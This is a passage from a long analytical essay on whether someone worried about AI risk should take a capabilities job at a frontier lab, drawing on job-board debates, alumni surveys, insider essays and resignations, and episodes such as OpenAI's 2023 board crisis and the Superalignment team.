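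Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, was even more optimistic about how quickly people can start. He told Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026 that someone without a background in AI can very possibly get into operations, communications or policy roles within a couple of months. He also mentioned surveys in which organisations often named operations staff as their scarcest people. His estimate of the time needed is one adviser's impression, and it covers non-technical roles. If he is right, applicants willing to do work other than research have less need of a lab job as a way into safety work.

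80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, however, tells people who already work at a lab that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and that dozens of current and former employees have used such influence. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a policy researcher, left and founded the AI Futures Project.

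Leung and Kokotajlo worked in governance and policy, and 80,000 Hours credits them with achievements that came after they left. Their careers are better evidence for learning at a lab and then leaving than for staying there as an engineer. The first example is more relevant to an ordinary employee, because any group of staff can raise a complaint. But we can't tell from a list of successes how often this works unless we also know how many people tried.

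### The dispute over OpenAI's job advertisements

80,000 Hours runs a well-known job board that described its jobs as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. A critic found that it listed posts such as IT support and prompt engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. Replying in February 2024, 80,000 Hours analyst Benjamin Hilton still defended listing lab jobs outside safety, on the grounds that they could be the best career step for some readers. The organisation removed the prompt-engineering post.

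That July, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing any OpenAI jobs, including those in safety and security. OpenAI had promised a safety team a fifth of its computing power and, as far as he could tell, had given it far less. It had also used agreements that stopped former staff from criticising it. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there if they had an explicit plan for dealing with the company, but he thought this took skill and background knowledge that a public job board cannot select for.

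Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety, but that a listing was not an endorsement of the employer. About a month earlier, he had limited OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world is better off if the models don't leak. He expected safety staff might have little political power inside OpenAI, but still thought their work could be very important.

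Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a job that was safety work in name only. He gave the example of a research post on OpenAI's Alignment Science team, which he thought had a 60 percent chance of being closer to a capabilities job with some lip service to alignment. Barnes was more willing to trust the team's description of its own work. He said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year, or if it rewrote its goals to give safety less weight.

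An applicant can apply the same test by reading a team's publications before accepting an offer. The test would wrongly exclude teams that do good work in secret and include a team that publishes one safety paper a year but otherwise works on products. The graduate doesn't need the test for the pretraining offer, because the lab doesn't claim that job is safety work.

Other participants worried more about the effect on readers. Elizabeth argued that anyone capable of useful safety work at OpenAI already knows the company is hiring, so the advertisement mainly sways people who are hesitating, by lending OpenAI some of the job board's reputation. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wanted the job board to compare working at OpenAI to working at a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought many readers would take a listing as an endorsement regardless of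 any disclaimers, and suggested a separate section for employers that 80,000 Hours really trusts. He said he would be more inclined to accept the existing approach if a survey found that fewer than about 10 percent of the job board's users saw listings as endorsements.

Such a survey would cost little and would test one part of Critch's argument, that an adviser who sends concerned people to a lab also makes the lab look safer to everyone who sees the advice. Barnes rewrote the board's disclaimers within two days of Raemon's post, which suggests that he took this possibility seriously.

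Barnes has since said the policy is not to post capabilities roles at frontier companies at all. He has also ruled out advertising a harmful job in the hope that a concerned applicant would do less damage in it than someone else, because he considers that too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. So 80,000 Hours might discuss the graduate's offer with her privately but would not advertise such a job. Critch draws a similar line between general advice and individual decisions.

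### Researchers' opinions and engineers' experiences

*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports a 2024 survey of more than 100 alignment researchers by AE Studio, a software company with an alignment research team. Roughly two-thirds or more disagreed that alignment and capabilities are mutually exclusive goals, and a similar majority disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities.

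This supports Expert 2's position that good safety research sometimes advances capabilities as a side effect. It provides little evidence about the pretraining job, where advancing capabilities is the purpose. The respondents were volunteers who already worked on alignment. Many of them do research that might advance capabilities, so they had some reason to want the answer to be yes. The survey did not cover capabilities staff at the labs, including any who had once planned to move to alignment and never did.

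Interviews with technology workers are more informative about what happens when an employee objects. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 people, across five continents. Their worries ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and company incentives limited what they could do, and even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns.

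These people resemble the graduate more than any of the experts do, because most of them had ordinary engineering duties and also had concerns. They had noticed the problems, and many had tried to act, but they lacked authority. Critch expects people in the graduate's position to persuade themselves that all is well, but many of these engineers knew that it wasn't.

Even staff hired to work on ethics have reported trouble influencing their companies. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in industry for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021). Interviewees described unclear accountability, incentives that conflicted with their work, and decision-makers who acted only under outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali and colleagues found that companies put product launches ahead of ethics staff's concerns, that managers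 wanted metrics, which were scarce for ethics work, and that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships the staff depended on. They also found that people who raised problems took considerable personal risks.

For *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (2020), Michael Madaio and colleagues worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies to design a checklist for fairness in AI systems. Work on fairness often depended on individual advocates who pushed for it without formal support, and a checklist could give them a process to point to. So one concerned employee can start such work, and it is more likely to last if the company makes it a rule.

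If decision-makers respond mainly to outside pressure, an insider may be most useful just after a scandal or a new law, when managers want to know what to change. She would need to have a specific proposal ready. Someone outside would also have to apply the pressure, and each critic who takes a job at the lab leaves one fewer person to do that.

All four studies relied on people who agreed to talk, and workers with an unresolved complaint may be more willing to talk than those whose manager fixed the problem. The workers' concerns were mostly about issues such as fairness, privacy and military use. Leaders of frontier labs, unlike those of the companies studied, often say in public that the technology could be catastrophic, so an engineer there doesn't have to convince anyone that the risk is a legitimate concern. She may instead be told that a safety team is already dealing with it, which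 is harder to argue against.

### Where safety trainees end up

The best career records come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. In 2024 it surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people, or 46 percent, replied. Of these, 49 percent had jobs or internships in alignment or control, and 29 percent did alignment research independently. One person (1.4 percent) worked on capabilities.

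That figure is probably too low. In a correction, MATS said that three alumni of those programmes had reported working on capabilities, but two answered too late to be counted. Including them would raise the share to about 4 percent (3 of 74). One of the three described their job as "Pretraining team at Anthropic" and another as a mixture of alignment and pretraining at the same company. The third helped start-ups meant to improve safety.

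The 54 percent who didn't answer matter more than the correction, because someone who has left safety for a well-paid capabilities job has less reason to fill in a safety programme's questionnaire. In 2025 Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, instead looked up alumni on LinkedIn and personal websites, and found 242 of the 292 people who had finished before that year. About 80 percent worked on AI safety and about 10 percent on capabilities, only a handful of them at frontier companies. That ratio of eight to one is much lower than the questionnaire's, though still good. Job titles are only a rough guide to the work people do.

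MATS also ran a newer questionnaire in the third quarter of 2025, which received 123 replies. According to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, the people who chose to answer were heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. MATS seems aware of the problem, as it admits in *Impact Analyst*, an advertisement for someone to collect better data, that its understanding of its impact is "still more qualitative than it should be".

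These records are useful to the graduate mainly as a comparison. They show that most people who start with safety training stay in safety, at least for the first few years. But MATS chose its fellows for their interest and ability in safety research, so they might have stayed without the programme. The records also cover moves from safety to capabilities, but she needs to know how many capabilities engineers ever move into safety.

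### How many lab employees work on safety

A junior researcher's chance of moving to safety work depends partly on how many safety posts a lab has. No public count applies one definition across the frontier labs. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, and that about 16 remained after a series of departures. OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023, so 30 people would have been about 4 percent of the staff.

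This is one former employee's estimate, and he had left in protest. It excludes most security staff and the people who keep current products from giving harmful answers, so a broader definition of safety work would give a larger share. The company has also grown a great deal since. The figure is still a reason not to count on an internal transfer. If 4 percent of staff work on safety and a tenth of those posts fall vacant each year, there are four vacancies a year for every thousand employees, and outsiders may apply for them too. A growing safety team would have more openings, and a colleague with a good record has an advantage over a stranger. But if a few dozen engineers in that thousand share the graduate's plan, most of them will wait a long time.

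### The rate nobody has measured

Nobody has published the rate at which people move from capabilities jobs to safety work. The case for learning first depends on that rate, because without it we can't use the break-even calculation to tell whether the lab route beats applying to safety teams directly. Neither the experts who favour learning first nor 80,000 Hours offers an estimate. Expert 1 warns about people who never get round to safety work, but doesn't say how common they are.

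A researcher could roughly estimate how often capabilities staff move into safety work without any help from the labs. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a long list of contributors, sorted by the part of the project they had worked on. The researcher could look up everyone listed under pretraining and count how many work on safety now. Most of those people probably never intended to move, so the result would understate the chances of someone who wanted to. A short questionnaire asking what they had planned when they joined would help with that, if they remembered and answered honestly.

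Until somebody does this, the graduate has to estimate her own chances from smaller samples. She could ask the lab how many people moved from the pretraining team to a safety team in the past two years, and ask to speak to one of them. She could also ask the safety team that turned her down what would make it reconsider, and whether two years of pretraining work would.

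## Essays and testimony from people who joined, refused or left

Nobody can say how often capabilities engineers move into safety work, but quite a few people have publicly explained why they joined a lab, refused to, or resigned. Most of them wrote on LessWrong or on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Their arguments are much easier to check than their accounts of what happens inside the labs.

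### Arguments for taking the job

One LessWrong commenter thought a capabilities job was the best choice for most junior people who worry about existential risk and want technical work. The commenter expected AI that could pose such a risk to be at least six years away, and so thought most people would do over half their good more than five years in the future. Until then, the commenter argued, they should learn as fast as they can, and safety has too few mentors and grants to support them all. The commenter also thought the harm would be small, estimating from a ratio of about ten people in capabilities to every one in alignment that a year of capabilities work plus a year of alignment work would do 90 percent as much good as the alignment year alone.

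This is the break-even calculation again, with an hour of lost time weighted the same as an hour of safety progress. It also depends on there being six years to wait. The commenter added that the job should preferably apply AI to something, not help build general AI, and that people should avoid companies with bad safety cultures that are openly trying to build it. This excludes the graduate's offer, or nearly does. An applied job does less harm but may also teach less. Another commenter replied that research on vision models had contributed very little to later work on language models, apart from general programming skills.

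A commenter on Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) disagrees with the post and defends being nearby more directly, recommending even capabilities jobs at major labs. The commenter argues that if a worried graduate declines such a job, someone who doesn't share her worries will do the work about as well. The commenter also thinks that a capabilities engineer may see developments that the lab keeps from its safety staff, and that colleagues will find her harder to dismiss than a safety specialist, whose warnings about extinction they may discount as part of the job.

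The commenter supports this by observing that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge. That would give the graduate some influence over her colleagues, but it would give them far more over her. If a thousand people all ended up at the average of their starting views, her colleagues' average view would move a thousandth of the way towards hers, and hers would move the rest of the way towards theirs.

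The point about access is stronger, although Joe Rogero disputes it in his 2025 essay telling engineers to refuse these jobs. He expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers, especially as the stakes rise. Some of those researchers already say in private that they would raise the alarm, and a newcomer is unlikely to know more than they do. A whistleblower can usually act only once, and she may wait too long because there may be no single moment when the danger becomes obvious. Still, an engineer on call for the largest training runs would probably notice an unusual run before most safety researchers did.

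### Refusing even the safety jobs

Rogero's criticism includes technical safety researchers, whom Critch exempted from his. He thinks most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling and leaves the hard problems unsolved. For example, a test for a dangerous capability can become a target for engineers who want to improve the product. He also rejects the argument for joining a lab to learn, because anyone a frontier lab would hire for machine learning research can probably do good research elsewhere already, and he considers the labs poor places to find a mentor.

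Ellen argues that technical safety research at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind does net harm, for four reasons. Safety researchers cannot keep up as other engineers make the systems more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Their findings help the company sell products and can inspire colleagues to build new capabilities. Managers under competitive pressure can reassign safety researchers to other work. And the researchers' presence makes the lab look serious about safety, which helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and market to customers.

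The first two reasons also apply outside the labs. If nobody can make these systems safe, an independent institute can't either, and a lab can use a published technique wherever its inventor works. The other two are specific to labs. Ellen's evidence for the third was weak. He had only heard through a chain of acquaintances that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their hours on its Gemini model, and he said he couldn't confirm it. The fourth is the false sense of security Critch described, but here it comes from the safety team, which Critch had exempted.

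Following this reasoning, Ellen would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join the labs, because the safety community could then make clear that it doesn't condone what they do. The commenter who wants a worried person in every post takes the opposite view. Ellen's preference makes sense only if the public would notice the difference and act on it before the less careful staff did any damage.

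A reader of Rogero's essay asked how anyone would align the most advanced AI if the companies building it employed no alignment researchers. The reader argued that outsiders might find a method, but someone at the lab would have to adapt it to the company's models and persuade managers to use it. Someone in the thread replied that capabilities staff could probably follow a complete and reliable manual written by outsiders, and that if alignment researchers advised Anthropic against training its next model, the company couldn't follow that advice for long.

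Nobody has a complete manual for making AI safe, and partial methods take more skill to apply. One researcher, about to join a frontier lab's safety team, published the reasons for and against doing so. The researcher wrote that most of the promising approaches to AI safety began outside the labs, which adopted them once they looked useful. The research group Redwood Research, for example, pioneered AI control. A safety researcher inside the lab can shorten the route from an idea to a deployed system, and has access to unreleased models and large amounts of computing power. The drawbacks the researcher listed were less freedom to choose problems, views that might shift without good reason, and the risk that the company would use the work for publicity.

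So labs need some people who can align what they build, but because so many others want these positions, a well-qualified applicant with an offer from an independent group may still do more good by accepting it. The graduate has no safety offer, so the dispute matters to her only later, when she might transfer to the lab's own safety team. If Rogero and Ellen are right, the transfer wouldn't make up for her two years of pretraining work, and she would have to leave the company to do any good.

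### Joining with objections on record

Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, where he studied the dangers of advanced AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he writes that the technology Anthropic builds has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be able to impose such a risk and that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

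He joined anyway because he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm. He thinks a leading company can show what careful testing looks like, publish evidence of danger from its own models and support regulation. He also feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic, though he admits this comparison is tricky because it depends on what its staff would be doing instead. Nor does he think the decision depends on whether the whole company does good, since a person can do good work inside a harmful institution.

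One critic called the essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic that somehow reached the opposite conclusion. The critic's best point was that Carlsmith might achieve more by campaigning for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith weighs the objections differently. Carlsmith says much of his uncertainty is about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere. He chose not to explain how he compared the alternatives, so readers can't assess what may be the most important part of his decision.

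Carlsmith also describes his precautions. He needs Anthropic's approval only for writing about his work there, and if he finds he can't write as much as he wants about other things, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably resign or see his Anthropic shares lose value. A commenter asked why he would accept shares at all, when he might one day have to conclude that a model was too dangerous to release. Carlsmith concedes that some risk of distorted incentives remains.

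His job is to shape Claude's behaviour, so he isn't standing nearby in Critch's sense. He was also an established writer who could negotiate the terms on which he would speak. The graduate probably couldn't get a similar agreement, but she could publish her reasons for joining and live on much less than her salary.

### The proposal to speak publicly

Two months earlier, in *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński (2025) made a similar request of worried lab employees. (Ishual is the pen name of Samuel Buteau.) They want people who join a lab to reduce existential risk, believe the current race could well lead to human extinction, and would prefer a ban on building such systems until researchers know how to do it safely to say so publicly. These employees can call the ban "plan A" and their lab work "plan B", and keep working for the company's success until the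 world agrees to stop.

The proposal also calls on employees with influence to press their lab to promise not to retaliate against those who speak out, and to announce any refusal publicly. It says friends and colleagues in the safety community should admire people who join and speak out, and be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and stay quiet. The authors think silence lets people hide that they mainly want an interesting, well-paid job.

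A statement like this would remove much of the false sense of security among outsiders. A politician could hardly take comfort from the number of worried people at a lab if those people were asking governments to stop the lab and all its competitors. The statement would do less for the speaker's own judgement, since Ishual and Bagiński themselves say that the lab's corrupting influence is the same whether or not a person speaks out. The speaker might even come to treat the statement as her contribution and stop looking for anything more useful to do. It also adds no safety work, so outsiders would understand the problem better but the lab would have no more people working on it.

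Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, commented on the proposal that he would be shocked if more than 50 of the thousands of lab employees called for everyone to shut down. Nate Soares, who has written a book arguing for a global ban, replied that even 12 respected people at a single lab could change what their colleagues felt able to discuss. He thought policymakers would take more notice of lab staff asking for a halt that included their own company than of general warnings about risk.

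An OpenAI researcher had already commented on the post that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe "seems really bad", and that he wished the developers could coordinate to avoid it. Other commenters welcomed this. Nanda pointed out that even people who oppose a ban could agree with the comment, for instance because they expect to solve alignment in time. Another OpenAI employee said he felt good about accelerating capabilities there and thought there was only a tiny chance of AI killing or disempowering everyone in the next few decades. If all these people spoke publicly, outsiders would learn that lab staff disagree. That would be less dramatic than a united call for a ban, but it would give outsiders a more accurate picture than the impression that the experts have everything under control.

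### What speaking costs

The consequences of speaking openly seem to vary a lot between labs. Someone who works on capabilities at Anthropic commented on Ishual and Bagiński's post that a worldwide moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement, and that regularly saying such things inside the company had not caused them much trouble. A commenter who had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind remembered "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, mostly at OpenAI. In hindsight, the commenter said, there was often nothing specific to fear, but the fear persisted even when they hardly minded whether they stayed or left.

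Nanda doubted that a lab would fire anyone for a single outspoken remark. He expected it to stop letting the person speak to the media, and said companies often insist on the right to edit podcast interviews. He worried more that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as troublemakers, and that the researchers would then find it harder to influence important decisions. He recommended arguing the case in internal memos and discussion channels instead. Soares agreed that a little-known researcher might do more good that way, but thought that a lab that stopped its staff from calling the race reckless would be using their research to make itself look safe.

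The trade-off is easier for the graduate than for Nanda. She has little influence with senior managers to lose, and few journalists would ask for her opinion. But she may need those managers' goodwill to transfer to safety, and a new employee is easier to dismiss. She could reduce that risk by stating her views during the interviews, when the worst outcome is losing the offer. One commenter warned that if the community made public statements a condition of respect, people would feel pressure to say things more extreme than they believed.

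### Changed views and misplaced trust

Personal accounts suggest that a workplace can change someone's views without giving them new reasons. One LessWrong commenter knew a person who disliked advertising, joined Google, grew more positive about it, and went back to disliking it after leaving. As the commenter described it, no particular argument or fact explained either change. This is one second-hand story about advertising, but if the person had simply learned something at Google, they would probably have kept their new view after leaving.

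An academic who worked with OpenAI researchers on a 2020 report about trustworthy AI development described the experience in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. The academic came to trust OpenAI more because those researchers had supported, and in some cases proposed, independent oversight and protections for whistleblowers. Meanwhile, without the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were writing contracts that could let the company take away departing employees' shares if they criticised it. The academic says that all of the report's OpenAI contributors have since left, and that some gave the impression of feeling like "useful idiots".

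Critch described this mechanism but gave no evidence for it. The researchers' sincerity led an informed outsider to take them as a sign of what the company was like. The academic expects that co-writing the report also made OpenAI look more trustworthy to others, and adds that the flow of idealistic people into companies weakened the universities that could have provided independent criticism. But these employees worked on policy and governance, so their jobs were about reducing risk. Critch's exemption for people with real safety duties doesn't prevent this kind of misplaced trust. An engineer with no public role would probably mislead fewer people.

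### A resignation from pretraining

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He had spent three years at the two companies doing pretraining research, the kind of work the graduate has been offered. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, his posts drew more than 125 million views.

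Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it well but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He also said that executives and senior researchers at the labs privately expressed fears that they toned down for the press. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that colleagues at Anthropic described the next year or two to him as "crunch time for humanity".

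If Coxon is right, Anthropic's staff were frightened but kept building. They told themselves that a worse company would otherwise win, not that the work was harmless. This fits Critch's claim that standing nearby doesn't help. It fits less well with his claim that standing nearby makes everyone feel safe, because the reassurance went to outsiders, who heard the careful public version.

Two people who stayed at Anthropic backed Coxon in public. International Business Times reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another safety lead, recommended Coxon's posts in a personal capacity, according to LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). This suggests that senior safety staff at Anthropic can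 speak bluntly, but not that Coxon made it possible, since Soares had mentioned Hubinger a year earlier as someone who could say such things and keep his job.

Coxon's forecasts deserve less weight than his observations. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, but working in pretraining gives him no special ability to predict this. He also told Axios, as Mint reports, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. There is good reason to believe that admission, because it weakens his own accusation.

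Coxon's case gives some support to a plan that Critch didn't consider, which is to join a lab, learn what happens there and leave with a public warning. By the earlier estimate, three years of average capabilities work brings AI forward by about 47 minutes, and Coxon, who was good enough for two frontier labs, probably brought it forward by more. But millions of people heard his warning, and they couldn't dismiss him as an outsider. The next person to try this can't count on the same attention, and Coxon doesn't seem to have planned this when he joined.

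People who resign can also become competitors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and an April Fools' post, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, proposes that Anthropic's worried staff leave to found a safer lab. Coxon has instead called for companies to coordinate and suggested a temporary ban on improving models, so Critch's complaint about new labs doesn't apply to him.

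### People who stayed

Nanda thinks his work at Google DeepMind is good for the world because of his research and because he has made the company safer in "various targeted ways". He argues that insiders at a large company learn that different people, with different priorities, approve media interviews, choose training methods and handle security, while from outside the company looks like a single actor. Insiders can also work out which of these people are open to persuasion.

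The Anthropic capabilities employee who favours a moratorium gives another reason for staying. This person believes it is valuable for Anthropic in particular to have more influence, but considers the faster progress a downside. The employee would probably quit if many people at rival labs felt the same way, but doesn't believe they do. This is the argument for helping a careful lab win, and it would be just as strong if the employee never mentioned safety at work. In the comment, the employee doesn't mention any decision that changed because they were there.

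Both give reasons for staying other than being present, and Nanda's influence comes with a safety job. His claim may well be true, but he does not name the changes he brought about in his comments, so readers cannot judge whether the company would have made them without him. He may not be free to give details. Accounts of quiet influence generally have this problem, because an employee who talks publicly about winning an internal argument may find the next one harder to win.

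### How pay, contracts and silence distort testimony

One honest account is enough to show that something can happen, but not how often. The academic's comment shows that sincere employees can make an informed outsider trust a company too much, and Coxon's career shows that three years of capabilities work doesn't always remove a person's fear. People with dramatic reasons for joining or leaving write essays, but an engineer who slowly stopped worrying may not know that she changed and has no particular reason to write about it.

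Pay encourages people who stay to think well of the company. Employees at Google can sell their shares on the stock market, but those at Anthropic and OpenAI have had only occasional chances to sell, so their wealth may depend on the company's success for years. Coxon left after four months, two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so nobody can plausibly accuse him of exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to raise the shares' value. People outside the labs have incentives too. One of Rogero's critics noted that if a fun, well-paid job can bias someone towards believing that ordinary deep learning will solve alignment, a pleasant research job at a nonprofit can also bias someone towards theoretical work.

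Contracts have prevented some testimony. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees' shares conditional on their silence. Anthropic also had secret agreements against criticism, which Carlsmith says it has ended and no longer enforces. The lack of complaints from people who left in those years is therefore very weak evidence that they had none. Current employees face other limits. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely checked papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Some evidence of danger may be missing because nobody wanted the trouble of trying to publish it.

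Readers can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interests, such as Carlsmith's estimate of the danger from his new employer's technology. They can also compare what a person wrote before taking a job with what they write later. Carlsmith published his main views about AI before he joined and says he may change them, so in a few years readers will be able to see which views changed and whether he gives reasons.

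## What concerned insiders changed at the labs, 2015 to 2026

Private influence is hard to verify, but the public record of the labs' largest decisions provides evidence on three claims in Critch's argument. If he is right, concerned people without safety duties should seldom change what a lab does, their presence should give outsiders unwarranted reassurance, and the wish to be present should lead people to start new labs. The evidence is clearest on the last claim.

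### Three labs founded for safety

In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he wrote in an email to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before. In December Altman, Musk and several researchers announced OpenAI, a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges.

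OpenAI tried to limit the rivalry this created. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI has never announced that it was doing this.

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI and directed the work that scaled up its language model GPT-3. He left at the end of 2020 with a group of colleagues, and in 2021 they announced Anthropic, which they described as an AI safety company. They argued that researchers need the most capable models to study the dangers those models pose. Richard Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, replies in his history of the field, *What just happened?* (August 2026), that Amodei's earlier push on behalf of OpenAI did much to create the race that Anthropic now gives as its reason for competing.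 Ngo also thinks Amodei at first intended Anthropic not to advance capabilities. Because Amodei didn't say so publicly, it was harder to object when the company began to advance the frontier of capabilities.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, left in May 2024 and a month later announced a new company, Safe Superintelligence, with two partners. They said they would advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. Investors gave them $1 billion within three months.

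Critch may have had OpenAI in mind when he made his prediction in 2018, but Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence came later and fit it well. Concerned insiders left OpenAI and started both. But they were research leaders who wanted control of a company, and they did not found either lab to give junior engineers a place near safety work. Some of this competition would also have developed without them. Ngo rejects the claim that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, since computing power was getting cheaper for everyone. In the race models, the founders' choice was good only if their lab was much more careful than the one that would otherwise have taken its place.

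### A seat at the table

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where Carlsmith later worked, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI hardly needed the money, and Open Philanthropy said it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, including a say in how OpenAI handled safety and governance. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

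A director has much more power than an engineer who has influence only if someone consults her. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined it the same year. On 17 November 2023, Toner, Sutskever and two other directors dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever signed it too. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

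Most of the people who signed had ordinary research, engineering or business jobs. This is the clearest case of people without safety duties changing a decision at a frontier lab, and they used their power to defeat the directors who were supposed to hold the company to its mission. It would be unfair to call the letter a vote against safety, because the board had told staff almost nothing about its reasons and many of them feared that the company would collapse. They also stood to lose money, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Engineers who might have sided with her didn't know any of this when they had to decide whether to sign.

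Oliver Habryka has criticised a similar hope at Anthropic. He summarised the company's plan as being the good guys and doing a lot of capabilities research to get a seat at the table when AI becomes really dangerous. He didn't think the plan was doomed, but he thought it required trust in Anthropic's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of the people who ran FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. Without that trust, he wrote, the plan only adds another player to an arms race. OpenAI's crisis showed a further weakness. Its directors had the votes to remove the chief executive, but they couldn't uphold their decision once the staff and the largest investor opposed them.

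### When staff refuse a project

Employees had more success opposing their managers at Google in 2018. The company had a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Around 4,000 employees, about 5 percent of the workforce, signed a letter asking Google to leave the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

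Hardly any of the protesters had jobs that involved choosing Google's customers, so ordinary employees can change a decision by acting together. But the circumstances were unusually good, because the one contract they wanted dropped brought in a tiny part of Google's revenue and newspapers were covering the dispute. If the graduate with the pretraining offer and her colleagues asked a frontier lab to stop training larger models, they would be asking it to give up its main business.

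The victory was also limited, because the Defense Department continued the project with other contractors and Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles in February 2025. Employees would have had to win the argument again, at a company that had become less tolerant of protest.

### The promise to Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI said it was dedicating 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem, and it could spread that amount over the four years. The promise did not cover computing power secured later, so if OpenAI's capacity tripled in a year, the same amount would be less than 7 percent of the new total.

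The team didn't get even that. Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. When US senators asked about the promise that summer, OpenAI replied that it had always covered safety efforts across the whole company. The announcement said that many teams would contribute, but it introduced the new team and the 20 percent in the same sentence, so the people hired for the team had good reason to connect the two.

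Here the false sense of security that worries Critch came from a company's announcement and the reputations of two respected scientists. Capabilities engineers contributed little to it, although they were using the computers the team was asking for. A student comparing employers in 2023, or an official wondering whether the labs needed regulation, could reasonably have counted the promise in OpenAI's favour, though nobody has measured how many did.

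Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team the two had led. Anyone who had relied on the team's existence now had public evidence that things were worse than they had seemed, but only because its leaders were willing to leave.

The best-documented reform that a concerned insider has caused at OpenAI also came that month. Kokotajlo had resigned in April and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper then published the terms in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them, and within a week OpenAI was telling former staff that it would not enforce them. It later confirmed to the senators that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares,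 but its reply left unclear whether it could still exclude a critic from the occasional events at which staff can sell their shares.

Kokotajlo got this result by leaving, giving up money and letting a reporter cover the story. He had to have worked at OpenAI to know about the agreement, but an ordinary engineer would have received the same papers when leaving and could have done what he did.

### How alignment research sped up the labs

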